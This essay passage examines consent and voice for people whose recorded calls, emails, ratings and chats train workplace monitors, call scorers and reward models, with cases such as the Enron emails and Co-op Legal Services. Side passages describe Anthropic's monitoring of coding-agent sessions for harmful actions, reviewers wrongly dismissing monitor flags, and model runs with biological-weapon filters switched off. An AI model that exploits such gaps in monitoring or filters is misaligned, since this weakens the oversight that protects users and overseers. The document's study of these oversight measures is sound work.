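# Consent and input from the people whose data trains oversight and monitoring models

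## The people whose behaviour is logged and the systems built from it

Organisations record people's calls, emails, ratings and chatbot questions, and some use these records to train software that judges conduct. The software may assess whether a phone call went well, whether an email breaks a company rule, or whether an AI system has given a good answer. In this section, *logged people* are those whose recorded behaviour, ratings or conversations are used to build or run a model that judges conduct. Labour law, data protection law and AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) each bear on whether logged people should have a say in what such a model rewards and flags. The ways of giving them a say range from an individual's right to refuse the use of her data to an elected committee's right to delay a system until the employer agrees terms.

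Suppose a telecoms company records all of a phone agent's calls. Her supervisor used to listen to a handful each month and fill in a form on whether she greeted the customer, solved the problem and stayed polite. The company now uses several years of recordings, with their forms, to train a model to predict what the supervisor would have written. The model scores every call she and her colleagues take, and the scores affect their bonuses. Her own calls helped set the model's standard for a good call, but nobody asked her which ones should be used as examples. The model also scores colleagues who join later, by a standard set before they arrived.

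Much of this is already routine. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes British call centres where software analyses every call instead of a sample, agents cannot see the criteria, and the scores can affect pay. The invented case adds one step, training on the agents' own calls. That step is technically ordinary, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a given supplier has taken it.

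The call scorer is an example of what researchers call *algorithmic management*, software that takes over managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring and assessing work. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, draws on AIM-WORK, a survey of workers in all EU member states in 2024 and 2025. It reports that 37% have their working hours monitored automatically. Only 9% are in the agent's position, where software both tracks what they do on computers, calls and email and helps evaluate them. Another 2% face physical tracking and automated instructions as well. *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, has a higher figure for a looser question, with 17% of workers reporting that a computer programme monitors their performance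 to a large or some extent.

A survey of employers gives a similar picture. In a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick EU opinion poll, published in October 2026, 42% of small, medium and mid-sized companies said that they use AI or algorithmic management. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 36% of the interviewed firms use it to monitor performance and productivity, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives the 36% as a share of the firms that already use such tools. The second reading must be right, because 47% named customer service as a use, which is more than the 42% who use the tools at all. Roughly 15% of the companies polled therefore use the tools to monitor performance. None of these figures measures how often workers' records are also used to build the software.

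### Monitors, productivity evaluators and reward models

The call scorer is a *productivity evaluator*, software that scores or ranks workers from records of their work. A *monitor* is a model that reads the activity of people or AI systems and flags anything that breaks a rule. A bank might use one to find messages in its traders' emails that look like tips about confidential deals. An AI company might use one to catch a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, deleting files without permission. An evaluator scores every worker continuously, while a monitor produces nothing about most people, but a flag may lead to a disciplinary case.

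Developers train a *reward model* on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, then train the system to get high scores. The judgements come from *raters*, people whom a company pays to compare or score AI outputs. Commonly, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their picks. If the raters tend to prefer long, confident answers, a chatbot trained this way will drift towards giving them.

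One piece of software can do more than one of these jobs. If the telecoms company later replaces some agents with an AI voice system and trains that system on the scorer's marks, the productivity evaluator also serves as a reward model. The agent's old calls then influence how the AI system talks to customers, possibly after she has left.

Legal texts divide the field differently. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law covering people who find work through apps, defines "automated monitoring systems" to include evaluation as well as supervision, so the category covers both monitors and productivity evaluators. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, quote that definition and add that algorithmic management itself still has no generally accepted one. They also separate systems that follow fixed if-then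 rules from systems that learn patterns from data. This distinction matters a lot to the people being logged, because a rule that flags every call longer than nine minutes uses an agent's records only when it runs, while a learned scorer uses them both to set the standard and to apply it.

Someone has to choose the data, labels, criteria, thresholds and permitted uses that determine what a model counts as good, bad or reportable. Together these choices are the model's *specification*. For a model that scores customer service calls, someone must decide whether to include recordings from the week when the billing system failed and customers were furious. If the labels come from supervisors' forms, and one supervisor was strict and another lenient, someone must decide how to handle the difference, because the model cannot match both. They must also decide whether tone of voice should count or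 only whether the customer's problem was solved, how low a score may fall before a manager is told, and whether that manager may use it to dismiss someone or only to offer coaching. Few of these are privacy questions. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

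An *alignment target* is the broader set of values, preferences or rules that an AI system's developers mean it to follow, such as "be helpful and honest". Choices about which raters to hire and what to ask them belong to the specification, which can fail to match the target. A developer who wants honesty, but whose raters only mark which answer they like better, may end up with a system that flatters. People who helped to choose the target would then have had no influence on the part that went wrong.

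### Whose records, and whom the model judges

Employees are the group most often both recorded and judged, but even for them the overlap is partial. A customer-service agent who resigned two years ago may still be in the training data of a model that will never score her. If the company bought its model from a supplier, it may have been trained on recordings of agents at another firm, in another country, with different accents and customers. Her former colleagues are then judged by a standard that no one at their workplace helped to set.

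When a company trains a reward model on the chats of people who use its AI product, or on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model evaluates the AI system and affects users only through how the product behaves. But the company may also run a monitor over the same chats to catch people who ask for help with fraud, for example, and that monitor evaluates the users themselves.

Raters supply judgements instead of conduct. The reward model trained on those judgements scores machines, but a firm that employs raters has good reason to check them too, for instance by measuring how often each agrees with the majority. A rater with unusual but considered views then gets a worse evaluation, and her views become rarer in the data.

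The data also includes people who never worked for the company, used its AI or rated anything for it. An obvious example is a customer on a recorded call, whose irritation may lower the agent's score even though the system doesn't score her. Others appear because somebody wrote about them, such as a job applicant in a manager's email or a patient in a doctor's notes. People in this group are the hardest to ask, because the company may not know who they are or how to reach them.

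### Four degrees of involvement

A company that claims to have involved people in such a system may mean any of four things, the weakest being that it told them. A call-centre agent finds a paragraph in an updated staff policy, and a customer hears that the company may record the call for "training purposes", a phrase that used to mean training staff. Being told lets people adjust their behaviour or leave, but nothing more.

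*Consent* is a person's free, informed and revocable permission for a stated use of their data. If a company asks a call-centre agent for consent to train a monitoring model on her calls, she can refuse or later withdraw, but her decision covers only her own recordings. The company can still train the model on calls from agents who agreed and, unless another rule prevents it, use the model to score her calls.

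*Consultation* is a right to be informed and heard before a decision, though the other side still makes that decision alone. Representatives usually exercise it for a group. They might warn the telecoms company that the scorer marks down regional accents, and the company would have to listen but could then go ahead without changing it. The value of consultation depends largely on timing. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover the system's design as well as its introduction.

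Sharing the decision goes further, and its most developed legal form is *codetermination*, a right that makes certain decisions require the agreement of employee representatives or a binding ruling in its place. In Germany these representatives are the *works council*, which a workplace's employees elect. It is separate from the trade unions and has statutory rights towards the employer. The council and the employer can put what they settle into a *works agreement*, a binding written contract that applies to the whole workforce. If they cannot agree, a *conciliation board* with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides.

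The four are hard to rank from weakest to strongest because consent and consultation give workers different powers. Consent lets an agent veto the use of her own recordings but gives her no say over the labels, the criteria or the threshold, while consultation gives her representatives a say in all of these but no veto. A company that offered only one of the two could still truthfully say it had asked its workforce.

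These arrangements suit employees best, because they have an employer to negotiate with and sometimes a works council to negotiate for them. Chatbot users and customers on recorded calls have no such body. One proposal for them is the *data trust*, in which trustees manage many people's data or data rights and have a duty to act in those people's interests.

### The Enron emails

The emails of Enron staff are the best-known case of people's work records becoming training data without anyone asking them. Soon after the energy company collapsed in December 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power and gas markets in the United States, opened an investigation into price manipulation in the western states and collected staff mailboxes along with many other records.

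On 5 March 2003 FERC announced that it intended to publish the material it had gathered, and gave those who had submitted it a week to comment. The emails had been submitted by Enron, not by the people who wrote them, and Enron did not reply. FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) justifies the release by the public's interest in seeing the evidence behind the Commission's decisions. Some companies had asked for time to review their files before the release, but FERC refused, reasoning that they "should know what they submitted".

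The Enron emails went online on 26 March. MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013) puts their number at more than 1.6 million. Within two days Enron had filed the first of seven motions to take material down, and employees were calling FERC's hotline about personal details on the internet. FERC temporarily withdrew the emails on 7 April. Its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) records that only after that did it set up an address where current and former staff could send requests. Requests had to be specific enough for officials to find the document, and the deadline was 17 April, three days after the notice appeared in the Federal Register (2003).

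FERC's staff later reviewed 124,697 documents that companies or individuals wanted removed. In three review orders, FERC marked a total of 29,085 of them, a little under a quarter, for permanent withholding because they held personal or other information unrelated to the investigation. The withheld material included social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations and a good deal of spam. So the objections had substance, and the writers could have raised them before the release if anyone had asked.

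By then Enron's emails had a second use. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International were building an office assistant program with US defence money and needed real correspondence to test it on. One of them bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004), counted 619,446 messages belonging to 158 users and kept 200,399 after removing duplicates and computer-generated folders. They wanted to know whether the collection suited research on software that sorts mail the way a person would. Such research treats the folder an employee chose for a message as the correct answer, so the private filing habits of Enron's staff became the labels.

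The collection also contains messages from people outside Enron. Its longest thread consists of 1,124 near-identical messages in the deleted items of Ken Lay, Enron's chairman, with a subject line demanding that he donate the proceeds of his Enron stock sales. Judging by the subject line, they were a protest campaign by members of the public, though Klimt and Yang took them for spam.

Researchers have used the Enron emails to train systems that rank an inbox or remind people of messages they have forgotten, and in 2013 a team at HP Labs used them to demonstrate a program that finds the commitments people make by email. MIT Technology Review claims that much of the software for detecting fraud and mining workplace behaviour had "somehow" been touched by the emails, but this is too vague to check. The people whose mail the software went on to sort or search would mostly have worked somewhere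 other than Enron.

Some of the writers were harmed more directly. Vincent Kaminski was a research director at Enron who had repeatedly warned about the company's practices. His exchanges about staff complaints and job candidates became public, and an applicant he had interviewed was upset to find out. Ten years later, a magazine reporter could still find a home phone number and the name of Kaminski's wife in his sent mail. Kaminski, who went on to work at Citigroup, remembers "LTOL", short for "let's take this offline", becoming popular in email in the years after Enron collapsed.

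## How logged behaviour becomes a standard of judgement

Researchers turned a habit into a standard in one step when they treated Enron employees' folders as the correct way to sort mail. A company that builds a call scorer does so through a series of decisions about what to record, who marks the recordings and by what guidelines, what the training rewards, where to set the threshold and what to do with the score. Different people usually make these decisions, sometimes years apart, and some of them would not think they were setting a standard for anyone.

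### What the company records

The telecoms company with the call scorer first uses software to turn call audio into text. The transcript records the agent's words but not her tone or what was on her screen. If the billing system froze and she fell silent for forty seconds, the transcript shows either nothing or a gap that looks like her fault. The IT department or the phone system's supplier usually settles such details before anyone has planned a model, often by keeping the default settings.

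Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. The recording typically comes with sentiment analysis, software that estimates a speaker's mood.

Staff sometimes influence this step because they can see it. Meta introduced software that tracked its employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen activity to help train its AI models. According to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026), more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the tool, and Meta paused it in June. Staff rarely petition against the later steps because they can't see them happening.

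The company must also choose which recordings to learn from, and a model that imitates supervisors needs calls that supervisors have marked. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), written at the call-centre software supplier Observe.AI, reports that human reviewers traditionally check under 5% of calls. If supervisors spent most of their listening time on new starters and on calls that ended in a complaint, the scorer has seen few ordinary calls by experienced people. An agent could point this out, but only if the company told her which calls it had used.

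### Who marks the recordings, and by what rules

The call scorer's verdicts come from the supervisors' forms, and a bank's email monitor might get its verdicts from compliance officers who review old cases. Supervisors need rules for filling in the forms. For example, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues give as a typical question whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Whoever writes the guidelines decides whether "OK, let me look" counts, and supervisors then apply that decision to thousands of calls.

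How the agent spoke shaped the examples, but the form has no place for her own opinion of the call. She may be able to dispute a bad mark. If she wins after the company has trained the model, her record improves, but the model doesn't change until someone retrains it. Letting her dispute marks before training would give her more influence over the standard, though it would take the company time. German law goes further by requiring the works council to agree to general assessment criteria.

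For reward models, an AI company writes the guidelines and raters apply them. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it* describes thousands of contractors who assessed users' prompts and chatbot answers for OpenAI. Each such record contains data from both the user who wrote the prompt and the contractor who assessed the answer. OpenAI removed some contractors after discovering that they had used AI to do the assessing, which defeats the purpose of paying people for their judgement. Raters influence the standard more directly than any other logged people, but they follow the company's rules, and the majority usually prevails when they disagree.

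### What the training rewards

Engineers train the call scorer to match the supervisors' marks as closely as possible. Its scores reflect whether customers' problems were solved only to the extent that the supervisors could tell and cared about it.

Settings that look technical can matter a good deal to the agents. If supervisors passed 95% of the calls they marked, a model that passes every call is right 95% of the time but catches no failures. Engineers often therefore make a missed failure count for more in training than a wrongly failed call. The heavier that weight, the more readily the finished model fails people. A data scientist at the supplier may choose it in an afternoon, without the call centre's manager or the agents hearing of it.

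Reward models need a different objective, because raters say which of two answers is better and not how good either one is. *Many Voices, One Reward*, a 2026 paper on automated judging, describes the usual method, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. The model gives each answer a number, r, and training fits those numbers to the raters' choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

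The left side is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the two answers have equal scores, the difference is 0 and the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, it gives about 73%, and if A scores three points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

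The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but it has no natural threshold for an acceptable answer. The formula also has no term for who the rater was or why she chose as she did. If seven in ten raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.85 ahead, and the model still reflects the three who disagreed. But developers then train a chatbot to score as high as it can, which moves it towards answers like A for everybody.

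### Where the threshold lies

A monitor scores each call by how suspect it looks, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the monitor to flag the call. Suppose a company checks 10,000 calls, of which 2% are truly bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 180 of the 200 bad calls and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so about 27% of its 670 flags are right.

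Most of the flags are wrong because bad calls are rare. If 10% of calls were bad, about two-thirds of the same monitor's flags would be right. The monitor sorts 9,490 of the 10,000 calls correctly, so the supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. That figure is flattering, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

The table adds two other thresholds with invented but plausible error rates. At the high threshold the monitor catches 70% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and at the low threshold it catches 97% and wrongly flags 12%.

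| Threshold | Bad calls caught | Bad calls missed | Good calls flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Low | 194 | 6 | 1,176 | 14% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 40 more bad calls and flags 392 more good ones, or roughly ten good calls for each extra bad one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags 49 more good calls for each extra bad one. Missed calls harm the employer and its customers, while wrong flags harm the agents. Usually a compliance or operations manager sets the threshold or keeps the supplier's default, and that manager will hear about a missed scandal sooner than about an agent who lost a bonus because of a wrong flag.

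If fifty agents split the 10,000 calls equally, each would get about ten wrong flags at the middle threshold. If three flags led to a warning, nearly every agent would get one. The wrong flags may also be unevenly distributed. If the software misheard one agent's accent and wrongly flagged 10% of her good calls instead of 5%, she would have about twenty to explain.

Checking the flags by ear shifts some of the burden back to the employer, since 670 flags at ten minutes a call take about 112 hours. Reviewers can also dismiss flags that are correct. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, describes automated monitors that check the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. In some cases human reviewers dismissed a flag as a false alarm and a faulty environment stayed in use. Those monitors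 were not judging employees, but a reviewer who hears nearly three good calls for every bad one may well start dismissing correct flags too.

Setting the threshold is probably the easiest step for workers to influence. The threshold is one number, the employer can change it without retraining the model, and workers' representatives can discuss it without knowing how the model works. But they need the counts of right and wrong flags, which exist only if the employer has checked a sample of calls, including some that the monitor did not flag.

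### What happens to the score

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the flag is used. If flags only prompt a chat with a coach, 490 wrong ones are a nuisance. Union representatives from eight British call centres, interviewed by Pannini and Benassi, put the effect of sentiment-related scores on variable pay at up to 40%. Agents in some of these call centres can ask a manager to review a call with a low score, while agents in others struggle to get a review. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This is evidence about how fair the process seems, but it doesn't show how often the corrections were right. Many managers also understood little about how the scores were produced, which limits what a review can achieve.

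Union representatives often gave input only after the employer had decided to adopt the software. By then the recordings, labels and training objective were fixed, sometimes by a supplier that had no dealings with the union, and the representatives could influence little except the threshold and the consequences.

Companies can also use records in ways that nobody had in mind when the records were made. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to models there without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. When the company discovered the gap, it had one of its models read every message people had sent in that period and flag dangerous biological content. The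 model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the others came from people assigned to test the models by provoking dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

Few people would object to that search, given its purpose. But the contractors were there to help train and test an AI system, and a monitor that was checking on them also processed their messages. They would not have learned about the monitoring just by agreeing to the use of their messages for training and testing.

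### Written criteria in place of logs

Up to this point the standard has come out of the logs, but it need not. Many evaluators are now general language models, of the kind behind ordinary chatbots, which a company gives a transcript and a written list of criteria. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe call-centre systems that answer yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and then write coaching notes. Nobody has to train such a system on the workplace's own calls. Burger King's headset assistant, which it is piloting in 500 American restaurants, can detect "please", "thank you" and "welcome", and a list of polite words requires no archive of past conversations. (Burger King describes the aim as coaching, and denies that it scores employees on particular phrases.)

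Developers can also train AI systems against such a list. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes how a criterion becomes a reward. A judge model receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and outputs true or false. The answer's reward is a fixed weight if the output is true and zero otherwise. The wording of the criteria and the size of the weights therefore determine what is rewarded. If "mentions a further product" has a weight of three and "lets the customer finish speaking" has a weight of one, a system trained on the total will learn to prioritise selling over letting the customer finish.

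*Open Rubric System* (2026) surveys earlier methods in which people, language models or both supply the criteria for judging. Some methods extract criteria from raters' past choices, so logged behaviour still shapes the standard indirectly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when a language model writes a basic list of criteria from the task alone, without seeing any sample answers, the list can make a judge less accurate than having no list.

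An agent whose employer scores calls against a written list of questions cannot change the criteria by withdrawing consent to the use of her data, because her recordings were never in the training set. At most she could object to the recording of new calls. Consultation works better here than with a trained scorer, because workers' representatives can read the list and argue about individual questions. The employer has little excuse for hiding the list, since showing it takes no technical work.

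People who read the list still cannot be sure how the model will apply it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and altered details that should not matter, such as the agent's name, a religious expression or how formally the agent spoke. They then asked 18 language models the same yes-or-no questions about both versions. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers changed. Altering information about the agent's past performance raised the rate to as much as 16.4%, so old scores can affect a new verdict even when the model has learned nothing from the workplace's logs. Instructions to be fair helped only a little. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it includes inconsistency as well as bias against a group.

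The standard depends on the model's set-up as well as the list of criteria. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared two language models with human judges on telecom and retail conversations held by AI voice systems, using three configurations. How well the models could replace the human judges depended on the quality being scored and on the configuration. An employer that changes its prompt or upgrades its model therefore changes the standard, even if the criteria stay the same.

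### Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, advises people on wills, probate and estates, and some of its callers are recently bereaved. In October 2026 The Guardian reported a whistleblower's account of how the firm uses AI on its staff's phone calls. According to *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), which retells the account, the system records and analyses the calls, assesses more than 50 aspects of each, and gives each a percentage score. The article also says that managers receive pass and fail marks, which they use to analyse performance. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), from bdnews24, adds that the system runs on an OpenAI model, that the firm had introduced it for dozens of staff within the previous two months, and that one aim was to boost sales.

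The whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". An employee objected to being monitored on "absolutely every word that you say", rather than having a supervisor occasionally listen in for compliance. The firm replied that the system supports staff and makes no decisions, and that reviewing every conversation allows better coaching. It also told Rose that it had received no formal complaints or grievances and that a recent staff survey contained no criticism of the system.

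Neither side's evidence is strong. The criticism comes from one or two unnamed people, so it does not show how dozens of colleagues feel. But the system is only two months old, so the lack of formal grievances offers little reassurance, especially since those who did object chose to do so anonymously.

Rose writes that the system "has been trained" to assess the 50 aspects. In press reports that phrase can mean that engineers fitted a model to past calls, or that someone typed 50 criteria into the instructions of a general model. With an OpenAI model and a list that long, the second is more likely, and in that case the firm would not have needed its staff's old calls. Asking what had happened to her data would not tell a call handler whether empathy towards a widow counts for more than mentioning another service. She would have to ask who wrote the list and how the points add up.

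A long list also allows more inconsistent answers. If the Co-op's system were as unstable as the models that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested, changing one irrelevant detail would flip around three to six of 50 answers. Some of the flips would cancel out in the percentage, but where a single aspect has its own pass mark, other answers can't offset a flip.

### Invented conversations

A company that wants to train its own scorer can do so without using its employees' calls. It can ask a language model to write thousands of imaginary calls, good and bad, and train on those. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a similar method for building a test of AI customer-support systems. A model generated the conversations, and a judge model was prompted to rate each from 1 to 5 for inclusion. The prompt's criteria for low quality included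 claims unsupported by company policy and incoherent behaviour by the customer.

The method produced a test set, but it would also work for training data. A filter like this could well remove callers who are upset, contradict themselves and ask the same thing three times. Any human agent would recognise such a caller, and a scoring model trained on tidy conversations may mark the agent down for how long the call took. A company using such a model could truthfully tell its workers that it had used none of their data, but they would have less influence on the standard than if it had.

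Raters can drop out in the same way. *Many Voices, One Reward* mentions research that used a language model's judgements in place of human feedback. People still contribute indirectly, because language models learn from text that people wrote, but those people are scattered across the web and were not writing with call centres in mind.

### Monitoring AI agents also records staff

Companies that give work to AI agents have reason to monitor them. An agent's log begins with an employee's instruction and usually contains her corrections, so a monitor meant for the agent also processes what she wrote.

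Anthropic described its internal monitoring in a risk report of February 2026. A language model checks sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for harmful actions. The check covers more than 90% of employees and produces around 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, software summarises what is left, and a researcher reviews the summaries and reads about 20 transcripts. By the end of August the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

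The aim is to catch the AI misbehaving, and nothing in the account suggests that managers use the results to judge staff, though the records could be used that way. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, used the messages people typed in Claude Code transcripts to estimate how long they had actually worked. It then measured the savings by dividing the estimated time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI. The purpose was to learn about the tool, but the same calculation could be done for each employee to evaluate their productivity.

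For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed internal Claude Code usage. In the usage data, Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. This finding describes the workforce as a whole and is harmless, but a manager could use the same data to question why one engineer steps in after every third action.

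A monitor's flag can also result from a person's mistake. If an agent deletes a shared folder because an employee gave it a careless instruction, the monitor may be right to flag the session even though the employee was at fault. Someone must decide whether such a flag may go to her manager, and the monitor's designers may not have considered this because they were focused on the AI.

Anthropic lets employees opt out of its monitoring. A "fairly small minority" have done so, some because they work with user data that needs privacy protections the monitor cannot yet provide. Opting out keeps an employee's sessions away from the monitor but gives her no say in what it classifies as harmful in everyone else's. If many people opted out, the company would be unable to see much of what its agents were doing.

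## Arguments for and against giving logged people a say

Writers on AI governance and workplace democracy offer four reasons, often mixed together, why a company such as Anthropic should give an engineer a say in what its internal monitoring treats as harmful: her work went into the model, the model is used to judge her, she knows things that are missing from the records, and anyone who holds power over people should answer to them. These reasons apply to different people and justify different amounts of influence, so a company can satisfy one and still owe something under another.

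### Contribution

The contribution argument has three premises: the call scorer exists only because agents handled calls and supervisors marked them, people whose work produces something valuable have a claim over it, and the agents did not give up that claim when they took the job. If all three are true, the company owes the agents something for using their calls.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, apply the idea beyond the workplace. The contributors they describe include the online workers who labelled ImageNet, a collection of millions of images used to train image recognition, and the photographers whose pictures ended up in it. They also count drivers whose phones supply traffic data to Google Maps. Much of this work is unpaid and unacknowledged. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask contributors for consent, let them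 opt out, and pay them.

The premise about having a claim is the weakest of the three, because contributing to something normally earns a person pay rather than control, just as a bricklayer doesn't choose a house's tenants. The agent can answer that the bricklayer knew he was building a house, whereas she was hired to help customers and the company later used her calls to set a standard for strangers. That is a good reason to ask her, and perhaps to pay her again, but not yet a reason to let her decide how low a score may fall before a manager is told.

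Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Right to AI*. They argue that data is a product of social life, so communities should own and manage it together, for instance through data trusts. On that view, the contributors as a group would control what happens to the recordings. But this only works if the recordings were common property to begin with, which an employer who paid for the calls will not accept.

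### Subjection

The subjection argument is that people who have to obey a rule should have a part in making it. Political theorists call this the all-subjected principle and use it to decide who should vote in a state. An agent has to meet the scorer's standard or lose part of her bonus, and possibly her job, so agents should have a part in setting that standard, regardless of whose calls trained the scorer.

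A principle about voting does not obviously apply to a telecoms company. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña defend applying it to companies by comparing a company's power over its staff with its power over everyone else. A badly run waste incinerator harms its neighbours and limits what they can do with their lives. Its employees breathe the same fumes, but the company also sets their goals at work and can change them at short notice. The two philosophers rely on an economic theory that firms exist because this open-ended authority saves the cost of negotiating a new contract for every task.

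The law therefore cannot protect neighbours and employees in the same way. A limit on emissions can protect neighbours without changing what the company is. But a law that listed in advance everything a boss may ask would remove the advantage of having a firm, so employees need a say in decisions instead. This reasoning closely fits the call scorer, because no employment contract fixes how many points empathy is worth, and the company can change the number next month.

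The usual reply is that an agent who dislikes the scorer can leave. González-Ricoy and Magaña answer that most people lose a great deal by leaving, which is why the threat of dismissal works. They also imagine a wealthy EU citizen who would lose nothing by moving to another member state. Few people would say that her government could therefore take away her vote. Leaving also helps less when the next employer uses similar software. The philosopher Orlando Lazar, in *Trust the System* (Blog of the APA, 2026), cites an OECD survey in which 55% of American firms used tools that monitor the content and tone of employees' conversations.

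González-Ricoy and Magaña defend giving workers final authority over the whole firm, which goes much further than a say over software. Someone who finds that excessive can still accept that workers should have a say over the scorer, because it is one of the places where the company's authority over an agent is most detailed.

### Knowledge

The knowledge argument is that people know some of the things that records leave out and that matter to whether they did their job well. For example, a customer service agent knows that she went quiet because the billing system froze, but the transcript doesn't show it. According to this argument, workers will share what they know if the model's builders ask, and the model will then judge better.

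Mushkani and colleagues cite as a precedent Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that planners were damaging American neighbourhoods by ignoring what residents knew about them. They add that models which generalise from large datasets can miss the norms of minorities. For example, a call centre's scorer might mistake directness that is ordinary in one region for rudeness.

This argument appeals to employers because they would get a better product, but it gives the agents less than they may think. The company can listen, learn about the frozen billing system, and still decide everything alone. If it could get the same information more easily, for example by logging system failures, it would have no reason to ask. The assumption that agents will share what they know is also shaky, because an agent who suspects that the company will use her explanations to automate her job has good reason to withhold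 them.

### Legitimacy

Lazar quotes Faizal Dualeh, who was fired from an Amazon warehouse for working below the required rate. His manager explained that "the machine fired you". According to the legitimacy argument, dismissing someone is an exercise of power over him, and power over people is rightful only if whoever holds it has to give them reasons and can be made to correct mistakes. A manager who attributes the decision to a machine neither gives a reason nor corrects mistakes.

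Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, apply a demanding version of this to the state. They argue that software performs an act of government when it allocates welfare or helps to decide immigration claims, and that the people it governs must have authorised it through their representatives. A telecoms company has no power to deport people, so the argument extends to it only if an employer's authority is enough like a government's. Readers who reject that premise can still think that anyone who can take away a person's livelihood owes her reasons and a way to get errors corrected.

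A rival definition bases legitimacy on what people accept. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as the audience's judgement that those in power use their power rightfully, and makes it depend on credible representation, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and review "with teeth". These conditions are sensible, but acceptance alone is poor evidence that a system is fair. Lazar also quotes Todd, who collects goods in a British supermarket's distribution centre and keeps hearing the phrase "just trust the system" at work. Workers who hear this for long enough may accept a bad system.

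Having a say in making a rule can make it more legitimate, but it doesn't protect the people subject to it from later mistakes. An agent who helped write the scorer's criteria two years ago can still be wrongly marked down by the software today. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point about AI products in general. It argues that the public needs a way to raise problems together after a company releases a system, just as voters can influence what a government will do and later withdraw their support.

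### Who has which claim

The four arguments lead to the same conclusion about a current company agent whose calls are in the training data, but to different conclusions about almost everyone else.

| Person | Contributed to the model | The model judges her | Knows what the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who resigned two years ago | Yes | No | Yes, about the job as it was |
| Agent who joins next year | No | Yes | Not yet |
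| Agent at another firm whose calls the supplier used | Yes | Only if her own employer uses it | Only about her own workplace |
| Rater for a reward model | Yes | No | Yes, about difficult comparisons |
| Customer on a recorded call | A little | No | Yes, about whether the problem was solved |

The legitimacy argument supports giving a say to the people the model judges, who are not always the people whose data trained it. A vote among contributors would include agents who have resigned and will never be judged by the model, but exclude future recruits, who will be judged by it every day. Someone has to speak for those recruits because they can't take part before they are hired. Current agents are not ideal for this, since they might accept a scorer that is hard on beginners.

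The reward model that raters train scores machines, so their claim to a say in it rests on their contribution and knowledge. But a rater whose employer checks how often she agrees with the majority is subject to that check as much as a call-center agent is to the call scorer, even if she is called a freelancer. González-Ricoy and Magaña cite an estimate that about one in three self-employed people in the EU work under conditions much like an employee's, and argue that such people should have a part in governing the firm that directs them.

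### Viljoen's relational account of data

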